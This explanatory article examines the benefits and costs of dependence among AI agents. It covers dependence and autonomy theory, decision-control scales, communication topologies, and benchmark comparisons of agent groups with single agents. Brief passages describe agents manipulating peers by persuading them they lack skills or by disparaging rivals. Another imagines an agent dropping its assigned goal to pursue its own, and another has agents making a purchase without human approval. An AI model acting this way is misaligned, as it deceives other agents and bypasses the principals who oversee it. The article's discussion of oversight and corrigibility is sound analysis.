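# Benefits and Costs of Independence and Dependence among AI Agents

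## What it means for an agent to be independent or dependent

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal. Most agents that companies now build are language models with tools. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a calculation, receives the result as input, and repeats this cycle until it returns an answer. A multi-agent system is two or more agents acting in a shared environment or on a shared task.

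Anyone who builds a multi-agent system has to decide how much its agents rely on one another. Agents can work alone, work in parallel without contact, exchange messages as peers, or take direction from another agent. Reliance lets an agent use skills and information it lacks, but it also has drawbacks. An agent that reads other agents' messages can pick up their mistakes, an agent under another's direction may drop its own instructions, and people find it harder to follow, correct or stop a group whose members influence each other. How the benefits and drawbacks compare depends on the task and on the meaning of "independent", which engineers, statisticians and safety researchers use for different things.

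An investment fund that wants an analysis of a company before buying its shares might set up three agents. The filings agent can search the reports that companies must file with their regulator. The news agent can search the web and a press archive. The modelling agent runs calculations. The fund is the agents' principal, the person or organisation they act for.

### Autonomy from whom, and for what

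The most developed account of what it means for one agent to need another comes from the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and several colleagues. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) argued that explaining why autonomous agents interact requires a theory of how they depend on each other. A later version of the theory, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), gives the full definition. Agent A depends on agent B for a goal when reaching that goal takes an action, plan or resource that B has and that A lacks or finds less convenient to use. Including convenience makes dependence partly a matter of degree. The news agent, for example, could perhaps estimate a profit margin without the modelling agent, but only slowly and badly.

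If A depends on B, B has power over A. *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) uses dependence to explain why an agent approaches others, and power to explain how it gets them to take up its goal. The paper also distinguishes needing an action from needing a resource. Someone who wants a word translated can ask a translator to do it or ask to borrow the translator's dictionary, and lending the dictionary interrupts the translator less. Similarly, when a colleague needs a figure, the filings agent can look it up or share its access to the database.

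Dependence can run one way or both ways, and *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of two-way dependence. It is mutual when two agents need each other for the same goal, and reciprocal when they need each other for different goals. Mutual dependence leads to cooperation, because an agent that abandons its partner undermines its own goal. Reciprocal dependence leads to exchange, where one agent can accept help and not return it. Sichman's agents therefore always prefer a mutually dependent partner when they can find one.

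On this theory, autonomy is the absence of dependence, so it needs the same details specified. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines it as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y in a given context, for a given goal. The question "Is the filings agent autonomous?" therefore can't be answered without those details. The filings agent is autonomous from the news agent for the goal of reading an annual report, but not from the modelling agent if it also has to compute ratios. It depends on whoever runs the filings database for nearly everything.

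*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) introduced a further distinction, between executive and motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set, while an agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. If the fund asks whether the company's debts are growing and lets the filings agent decide how to find out, the agent has executive autonomy. If the agent decides that a competitor would be the better investment and starts to investigate that company instead, its autonomy is closer to motivational.

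Castelfranchi regards the motivational kind as the deeper one, but he does not equate it with selfishness. An agent can adopt another's goal for reasons of its own, such as payment, a shared aim or (rarely) altruism. He distinguishes this from having a goal written in from outside, where the agent makes no real choice. It is unclear which of these describes a language model following its prompt. The prompt resembles an order, which an agent could in principle refuse, but training produced the model's readiness to follow orders.

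Dependence can add to an agent's autonomy as well as limit it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) point out in *Founding Autonomy* that belonging to a group limits an agent but can also make it more autonomous, because the group supplies powers and resources. The news agent has to wait for the modelling agent's calculations, but with them it can reach goals it couldn't reach before.

### A network of three agents

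A small case shows how needs turn into bargaining power. Suppose the fund gives each agent a section of the analysis to write:

- The filings agent is writing about the accounts and needs financial ratios, which only the modelling agent can compute.
- The news agent is writing about a recent factory closure and needs an estimate of its effect on earnings, which again only the modelling agent can compute.
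- The modelling agent is writing the valuation and needs last quarter's revenue. The filings agent can take it from the regulatory filing and the news agent can take it from a press release. Either will do.

Dependence theorists call the modelling agent's position an OR-dependence because any one of several partners is enough. In an AND-dependence, an agent needs all of them.

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* measures an agent's potential for negotiation over a task by summing over the other agents that can do the task and need something from the first agent in return. Each of these partners adds 1/(1 + p) to the total, where p is the number of rivals who want the same partner's help at the same time and could also repay it. The full measure also accounts for how able both parties are, but here every ability is set to 1.

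The modelling agent has two possible suppliers of the revenue figure. Both need its calculations, and no other agent is asking them for anything, so each adds 1/(1 + 0) and the total is 2. The filings agent can get ratios only from the modelling agent, and the news agent is competing for the modelling agent's time, so the filings agent's total is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The news agent's total is also one half, for the same reason.

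Two changes to the set-up show what drives the numbers.

| Set-up | Modelling agent | Filings agent | News agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source of revenue will do | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| The valuation needs a filing and a news item | 1 for each item | ½ | ½ |
| The news agent gets its own calculation tool | 1 | 1 | needs nobody |

The modelling agent has an advantage because the other two agents both want something only it has, while it can trade with either of them. It loses that choice once the valuation requires both a filing and a news item. The measure probably understates this change because it scores each request separately, and either of the other two agents could now hold up the whole valuation by refusing. In the last row, the news agent no longer needs the modelling agent. The modelling agent loses one of its two trading partners and the filings agent loses its only rival, so neither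 has an advantage over the other.

Bargaining may not matter when all three agents work for the same fund. The theory assumes that agents help only when they have a reason to, which Sichman makes an explicit principle of the model, but the fund would more likely just instruct its agents to help each other. The numbers are still useful because the term p represents a partner dividing its attention among several requests. Read this way, they show that the modelling agent is the bottleneck. The list of dependences also shows that a mistake by the modelling agent can enter all three sections.

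Power also depends on what the agents believe. An agent can depend on another without anyone noticing, but agents act on the dependences they know of. If the modelling agent does not know about the press release, it will treat the filings agent as its only source and give up its advantage. Agents can exploit this, and the 2022 paper lists several ways for an agent to raise its standing, including persuading another agent that it lacks a skill, giving that agent a new goal it cannot reach alone, and making rivals look less able.

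Some evidence from simulation suggests that agents benefit from attending to dependence. Falcone and Sapienza, in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, gave simulated agents a stock of coloured blocks and the goal of placing particular ones on a table, sometimes in stacks. The agents used a shared board to post requests and look for others to trade help with. When resources were scarce, agents that made use of dependence did better, even with untrustworthy partners. When agents made little use of dependence, trust mattered more. The simulation contained no malicious agents, so "untrustworthy" means only incompetent, and the result may not apply to partners who deceive.

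### Degrees of control over decisions

Whether one agent needs another is a separate question from which agent gives the orders. To describe who controls decisions, K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin developed a scale of decision-making control. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002), they define an agent's autonomy, for a goal it is actively pursuing, as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is "free from intervention by any other agent", whether a person or a machine. They assess autonomy separately for each goal. Their example is a thermostat, which keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but does not choose the temperature.

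Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, turn the definition into a representation with three parts: the set D of agents that make the decisions, the set G of goals that the decisions concern, and the set C of agents that must carry the decisions out. An agent's place in D and C fixes its style of decision-making:

- A command-driven agent is in C but not in D. It makes no decisions about how to pursue the goal and obeys those who do.
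- An agent in true consensus is in D with at least one other. All the deciders have equal weight, and they are also exactly the agents who carry out the decision.
- A locally autonomous agent is alone in both D and C, and the goal is its own.
- A master is alone in D, with at least one other agent in C.

*Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier demonstration by the same laboratory, in which agents chose radar frequencies for naval ships so that the radars did not interfere with one another. A locally autonomous agent looks for a free frequency for its own radar and treats the other radars' frequencies as fixed. A master picks its own frequency and then assigns one to each follower in turn. In consensus, every agent draws up a complete plan as if it were the master, and the group adopts the plan with the lowest estimated interference. In later experiments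 with radars, Martin and Barber found that no single framework was best in every situation.

The scale puts the locally autonomous agent and the master at the same end because both decide alone. This is a reasonable measure of one agent's freedom, but it leaves out the effect on the other agents. For example, when the modelling agent becomes master of the company analysis, the other two become command-driven.

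A more serious difficulty is that agents can influence one another without giving orders. Barber and Martin recognise three ways to intervene in an agent's work: change its environment, change its beliefs, or assign it goals and tasks. They count only the last as a direct reduction of autonomy, because an agent still has to interpret whatever information reaches it. Castelfranchi was stricter and included an agent's control over its own beliefs among the guarantees of autonomy. His view looks more useful for language-model agents, which receive assertions and orders alike as text in the same input. A modelling agent that reads "the fund has already settled on a discount rate of 8 per cent" may do exactly what it would have done if instructed to use that rate. Barber and Martin's scale is therefore best read as a scale of formal authority, since it can rate an agent as locally autonomous even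 when other agents' messages largely determine what it does.

### Who may message whom

Research on language-model agents tends to classify systems by which agents can communicate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025), provides the most relevant classification here. It compares four multi-agent arrangements with a single agent.

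The single-agent baseline has one reasoning loop, in which one model does all the observing, planning and acting, with its full history in one memory. It still counts as one agent if it uses tools or reviews its own work, because no other agent is involved. Kim and colleagues also matched the total number of reasoning steps, so the single agent got more rounds to compensate for working alone. Without this match, a team might perform better only because it did more computing.

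| Arrangement | Who may message whom | How a result comes about | In the company analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator; agents never message each other | The aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote | Three agents each write an analysis, and the fund receives all three in one file |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each agent message each other; the other agents have no contact | The orchestrator divides the task, checks what comes back and combines it over several rounds | An orchestrator assigns filings, news and modelling, and queries a figure that looks wrong |
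| Decentralised | Every agent may message every other | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus | The three agents argue over the valuation and agree on one |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised arrangement, with some messages between peers | The orchestrator keeps control while peers exchange findings | The news agent asks the filings agent for a date without going through the orchestrator |

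Kim and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so the aggregator in their independent arrangement does not compare the agents' answers. Comparing them would have added a form of error correction. Their results for independent agents therefore do not apply to systems that run agents separately and then take a vote.

These arrangements resemble points on Barber and Martin's scale. A centralised system looks like a master with command-driven followers, a decentralised one like true consensus, and an independent one like a set of locally autonomous agents. The match is loose because an agent can be allowed to send messages without having the authority to decide. For example, three agents could all message one another freely while one of them made the final decisions. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (steering what agents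 do), and treat an orchestrator's right to override the other agents as a further design choice.

An arrangement also does not remove the dependences among its members. If the three specialists work in the independent arrangement, the filings agent never gets its ratios because it cannot ask for them. Agents without contact can do only the parts of a task for which each already has everything it needs.

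### Three things called independence

In that table, "independent" means working without contact. In statistics, two agents' errors are independent when a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. In discussions of AI safety, an independent or autonomous agent is often one that acts without human control. A system can be independent in any one of these senses without being independent in the others.

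Suppose the fund runs three copies of the same model on the same annual report, with no messages between them. All three read a one-off gain from the sale of a building as ordinary profit, because the report's wording makes that mistake easy and the copies share the same weaknesses. Although the agents had no contact, their errors were correlated, meaning that they tend to occur on the same cases. If each agent misreads one report in ten and the errors are independent, all three will misread the same report one time in a thousand. If the errors always coincide, this will happen one time in ten. Three matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence when errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues measure how similar the agents' outputs are, but this does not show whether their errors are correlated, since similar outputs may be similarly right or similarly wrong.

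Agents can also communicate without their errors becoming correlated. The fund could use three different models with different sources and let them confer about who covers which subsidiary, but have each commit to its own profit estimate before it sees the others'. Their errors may then stay largely unrelated, even though they exchange messages all day. Whether different models make different mistakes has to be measured in each case, because it can't be inferred from which agents communicate.

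Freedom from human control is separate from both independence from other agents and independence of errors. A team with an orchestrator, constant messages and one underlying model could finish the analysis and buy the shares without anyone at the fund approving the purchase. Its members would depend heavily on one another and their errors would probably be correlated, but no human would be in control. Conversely, three agents on different models could work in isolation while each waits for a human analyst's approval before every search.

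Much of the older literature on autonomy concerned this relation to people. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, surveys the competing definitions in robotics. Some researchers define autonomy socially, as a division of responsibility between a machine and a person. Others define it as self-sufficiency, the capacity to get things done without help, together with freedom from outside control. The paper proposes a measure close to self-sufficiency, which is the share of the possible courses of behaviour open to a robot within a time limit that reach the goal. A thermostat in a room it can easily cool scores a perfect 1, even though someone else sets the temperature.

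A developer can thus choose how much an agent is controlled separately from how well it works without help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision distinct from its capability, and grades it by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scheme suits one agent with one user. In a large group, as Barber and Martin noted, the user may be far removed from what any particular agent is doing. The fund's analyst might approve the final report without ever learning that the news agent persuaded the modelling agent to use a different growth rate.

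Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do and to intervene in time. Corrigibility is an agent's or group's acceptance of correction or shutdown by its principals. Researchers use the off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that can let a person turn it off or prevent them from doing so, to study when an agent has reason to accept shutdown. The fund needs both oversight and corrigibility. Being able to read every message is of little use to the analyst if the agents carry on after an order to stop. Their willingness to stop at once also helps little if the analyst learns about the purchase a day later.

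## When dividing the work among agents pays

A group of agents can search several places at once, and its members can specialise. One agent's memory can hold only regulatory filings and another's only news. But the group no longer has everything in one memory. A single agent that has read a company's annual report can return to any line when it writes the valuation. The fund's modelling agent has only what the filings agent sent, perhaps five figures and a sentence about a lawsuit. If a footnote on page 140 turns out to matter, the modelling agent has to request it in another message, or it never learns that the footnote exists.

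Dividing the work should therefore help when agents can work on the parts in parallel and need to know little about each other's parts, and fail when every step depends on the details of the last. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly support this, but their results differ on how often groups outperform a single agent. Much of the difference is due to what each experiment held constant.

### Finance and Minecraft

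The main controlled comparison is Kim and colleagues' study of independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups. Its final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 260 configurations, each with one language model in one arrangement on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest dated from 2025. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools. A typical group had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement required one.

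| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
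| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8 per cent gain for centralised groups in finance means they completed 63.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for the single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. This average is little help in choosing a design because it combines large gains on one benchmark with large losses on another.

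To find out why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much, the researchers read the execution traces, which log each agent's steps. In one PlanCraft task, making a diorite wall, a single agent finished in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single instant look-up. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, the only part that needed its own agent. The messages among them used up computation the group needed to keep track of the blocks.

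In finance, the single agent searched the web for merger news, then searched company filings in little depth, and followed leads one at a time from its third turn to its seventh. In the centralised group, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered filings, and a third covered the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. This is close to how the fund divides its work.

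The two kinds of task differ in whether one agent's work changes another's. Each crafting step changes what the next step can do, whereas last year's revenue stays the same whichever agent looks it up first. Difficulty does not explain the contrast, since finance and PlanCraft have similar scores (0.407 and 0.419) on the researchers' 0-to-1 complexity scale. However, the study did not separately measure how well a task divides, so the explanation that agents' work interacts in one task and not the other depends on reading the traces after the results were known.

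### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead by counting turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response by one agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
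| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The extra turns matter because the researchers held total reasoning constant at about 4,800 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A single agent could spend about 670 tokens per turn. With 27.7 turns, a centralised group had only about 170 per turn, and a hybrid group had fewer than 110. On PlanCraft, keeping track of the state of the game used most of each agent's tokens, so communication left fewer for reasoning.

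More contact between agents did not lead to more success. Hybrid groups had the highest overhead and did slightly worse than centralised ones, though the difference could be due to chance. They also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who had which task. The rate of these failures was 12.4 per cent in hybrid groups, 3.2 per cent in decentralised groups and 1.8 per cent in centralised ones.

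Overhead also grows faster than the number of agents. The researchers fitted a curve in which the number of turns rises roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. Their own test with up to nine agents fits that conclusion only loosely. Groups running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while groups running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

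Coordination can be measured in time as well as in turns. *Avalon-M1* (2026) studies an organisation of agents led by a "CEO" agent, and measures the share of their total working time that they spend on messages, reports, hiring and other dealings with each other. If the CEO coordinates for 600 of its 1,000 seconds, and two specialists each coordinate for 100 of their 2,000 seconds, the share is 800/5,000, or 16 per cent. An agent's private planning does not count, since a single agent has to plan too. The share was 7.2 percentage points higher at the paper's budget level 8 than at the smaller level 4, so some of the additional budget went on coordination.

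A group does not necessarily finish sooner either. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compares one agent that receives the complete scenario of a simulated Mars rover mission with a group of agents that specialise in telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The group took much longer and used more tokens. Its decisions were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. One decision depended on all four specialists' findings, so specialising saved little and the group still had to combine those findings into a complete picture of the scenario.

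### A threshold at 45 per cent

Kim and colleagues also wanted a rule for deciding in advance whether to use a group of agents. They fitted a regression equation that estimates a configuration's success rate from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and a single agent's success rate on the task. The number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040 on its own and −0.236 when multiplied by the single agent's success rate, so extra agents help less where a single agent already does well. The two effects cancel when the single agent's success rate is 0.040/0.236 = 0.170 in the equation's standardised units, or about 45 per cent. Above that, the equation predicts that adding agents will make results worse.

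The idea is plausible because an agent that already completes most of its tasks leaves few failures for a group to repair, while the group still has to do just as much coordinating. The researchers checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it predicted correctly for 94 per cent of them. This check was not fully independent, because both benchmarks are among the six on which the equation is based. The journal version calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and even that may overstate how reliable the exact figure is.

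One problem is that the estimates are uncertain. The 0.040 in the calculation has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the two effects could cancel at a point far from 45 per cent. The −0.236 is statistically significant (p = 0.004) only if the 260 results are treated as independent. They come from six benchmarks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. The baseline result that survives this correction is that configurations succeed more often on tasks where the single agent succeeds more often, which is nearly true by definition and does not establish a threshold. Another surviving term is closer to the claim, since it indicates that arrangements with more error propagation do relatively badly where the single agent is strong.

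The effect of the single agent's success rate is also hard to separate from that of task structure, because Finance has a low baseline and divides well, while PlanCraft has a higher baseline and its steps must be done in sequence. The other benchmarks fit the threshold less neatly. On Workbench, decentralised groups gained 5.6 per cent although single agents already completed 62.9 per cent of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, single agents completed only 34.4 per cent of tasks, yet the success rate of centralised groups was almost a fifth lower.

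Comparing models on the same benchmark keeps the task fixed, and here the threshold fits the results better. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano fixed 5 per cent of the faults alone and between 25 and 35 per cent in groups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70 per cent alone and between 30 and 55 per cent in groups. But each figure comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Chance would produce part of this pattern, because a model that has an unlucky run alone will look both weak and much improved in a group.

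The full equation explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results that the researchers held back from the fitting. A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the measurements of overhead, redundancy and error propagation add very little to the prediction. This is less surprising given that the researchers used the same value of each measurement for an arrangement on every benchmark.

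The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It correctly identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly ranked the hybrid arrangement first for all three. Groups still helped all three models, especially where the single agent was weakest. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34 to 48 per cent, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 to 48 per cent. The fund could sensibly use the threshold by first trying a single agent on a sample of its own questions, then considering a group if that agent often fails and the questions divide into parts.

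### Comparisons at equal budgets

A fair comparison must give a group and a single agent the same amount of computation, which is difficult because computation can be measured in several ways. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens and limited the number of steps. Centralised groups still had almost the same success rate as single agents but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used roughly three times as many tokens when prompts and messages are included.

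A preprint from April 2026 controls reasoning more tightly and also explains why a single agent might do better. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that the members of a group pass on. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

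I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader of the full material will therefore be wrong no more often than an ideal reader of the messages.

A group could still do better than a single agent for two reasons. First, the theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models lose track of details in long or confusing material. Second, the theorem applies only if C contains everything that the group's members saw. If three agents each open documents that a single agent would never have reached, their messages can contain information that is not in C.

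To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela gave four models questions that require combining several facts, such as a chain of four look-ups about people and places. The models answered from memory, without tools. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five group designs: a chain of agents working through the steps, agents with parallel subtasks, agents with different roles, a debate, and several separate attempts with a judge. The single agent and each group as a whole had the same cap on thinking tokens, which are used for intermediate reasoning and don't include prompts or final answers.

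| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent, average accuracy | Best group design, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (roles) |

At every cap except 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At the higher caps, the averages are so close that the experiment is better evidence that groups gained nothing than that single agents won. The single agent often used fewer thinking tokens, though. On a sample of questions with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used around 250 thinking tokens when working alone and about twice as many in the chain of agents.

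With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain of agents considered about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning as the single agent did. On questions that only the chain got right, this breadth had usually helped, because the correct answer appeared in its reasoning far more often than in the single agent's. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the chain tended to drift from the question. In 23 of them, it had written down the correct answer but left it out of the final response.

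Tran and Kiela also corrupted the text of the questions to see when the single agent would stop outperforming the chain. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the chain did clearly better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not put the chain ahead. Groups may therefore help when a single agent can no longer tell good information from bad, but in these tests that took very heavy corruption.

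The main limit of this experiment is that it did not test parallel search, which groups should be best at, because the agents had no tools and nothing to look up. It is relevant to the fund's case mainly as a warning against dividing a reasoning task when one agent already has all the facts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined the same problem in nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's and part of Kim and colleagues'. Many comparisons set a group against one quick answer from a single model. A tougher test takes a vote among several independent answers from that model. Of 123 comparisons in which a group beat one quick answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers. Against either repeated answers or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Where the original researchers had matched a particular resource, the shortfall was only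 1.2 points. The audit does not show how often groups help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies deliberately and six of the nine were already sceptical.

The audit includes a formula for how many separate answers a debate is worth in tokens. With K agents, T rounds, and r as the share of one answer's tokens that the agent writes rather than reads, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

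The first part counts the agents' turns. The second counts their reading, since each agent reads a message from every other agent in each round after the first. With r = 0.2, a three-round debate among five agents uses as much compute as 15 + 8 = 23 separate answers. In an experiment with a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured about 22. The debate got 56.7 per cent of a set of exam-style questions right, while a vote over 16 separate answers did at least as well with fewer tokens.

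Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication could still raise accuracy. The agents may hold different pieces of the evidence, they may have an outside check such as a program that tests their answers, or they may be different models that make different mistakes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly find that groups add specialisation, but also cost and correlated failure. The fund's agents hold different evidence, but that alone is not enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a choice among five agents, their debate reached the right answer 18.2 per cent of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One agent with all the evidence reached it 92.5 per cent of the time. Every agent mentioned everything that it alone knew in only 6 per cent of cases. The model was weak by 2026 standards, so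 stronger models may lose less in this way.

Some groups of agents outperform a single agent on about the same budget. *AgentRadio* (2026) describes a system for long tasks in which four agents negotiate who does what and then keep track of each other's progress. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the group succeeded on 62.1 per cent of tasks at a cost of $19.45 per task. Six separate attempts by a single agent cost $17.76, and keeping the best of the six gave a success rate of 37.9 per cent. With a cheaper model from DeepSeek, the gap was 19.4 percentage points. Dividing the work without the later coordination did about as well as the six separate attempts at less than a third of their price, so most of the gain in success rate came from the agents keeping track of each other's progress.

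This result is compatible with the less favourable ones. The AgentRadio tasks were long, and a single Opus 4.6 agent completed only about a third of them, below the 45 per cent threshold. Tran and Kiela's questions were short, and the agents had nothing to divide except a chain of thought.

### How errors add up

Suppose the fund's analysis has five necessary parts, and each part is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five parts are right with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the analysis fails 22.6 per cent of the time. With ten parts, it would fail 40.1 per cent of the time. Suppose the fund then adds a checker that catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors. Each part is now wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the five-part analysis fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent.

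A single agent that works through the five parts in turn would also fail 22.6 per cent of the time, so dividing the work does not cause that failure rate. But a group adds hand-overs. If the work passes between agents four times, and each hand-over loses something essential 2 per cent of the time, the failure rate without a checker rises to 28.6 per cent. Correlated errors make a vote less reliable, but here they lower the failure rate. If errors in the five parts always fell on the same analyses, only 5 per cent of analyses would fail.

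The 4.9 per cent figure also assumes that the checker never introduces errors. If it caught the same 80 per cent of errors but made one correct part in a hundred wrong, the failure rate would be 9.4 per cent. The 80 per cent catch rate is optimistic too. Kim and colleagues found that groups in which agents check each other's work, through an orchestrator or a debate, made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents. If that reduction applied to each of the five parts, the failure rate would fall only from 22.6 to 17.9 per cent.

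The same study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times, and the researchers credit the difference to the orchestrator's checks. They estimated these factors from the tokens in execution traces, as a measure of the additional work that coordination failures cause. The factors therefore do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. It is hard to know what the measure means for independent agents, since they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the study's count.

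A more direct measure is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The researchers report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent groups and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones. The study did not include a vote among the independent agents, which might have removed some of their errors. It is safer to conclude that checking helps, but by much less than the trace figures suggest.

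### Groups of 45 and 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments from August 2026 with many more agents than the handful in each group discussed so far. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. All of them received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this group with its usual method, in which agents search separately and never communicate. Both setups used Claude Mythos Preview.

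| | Separate agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Assigned parts of the projects' core code | Wherever they chose |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 102,000 |

The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but it also had more code to search. Roughly half of the 266 flaws it found lay outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core code. The group used four times as many tokens but still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods.

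The group's members built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future. The experiment does not yet establish this, because it varied both the agents' freedom to choose where to search and their ability to communicate. A comparison with 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum would separate the two effects. The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout, with no sign of the ceiling at three or four agents that Kim and colleagues described. Its total budget was far larger than in their study, and its members hardly depended on each other, so if one agent overlooked a flaw, the others could carry on as before.

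Software projects whose parts have to fit together are harder for groups of agents. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Diyi Yang, the senior author of the research, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than of coding skill. AgentRadio's results suggest that a good procedure for communicating can partly make up for this lack.

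In its second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository, and had each group build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together. Others were told which teams to form, such as core programming, art direction and play-testing, or had a "CEO" agent that assigned work to all the others. These differences in the prompts had little effect.

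The choice of model had a large effect. Anthropic tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the shared code only when someone merges them. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of proposals that ended up in the game fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

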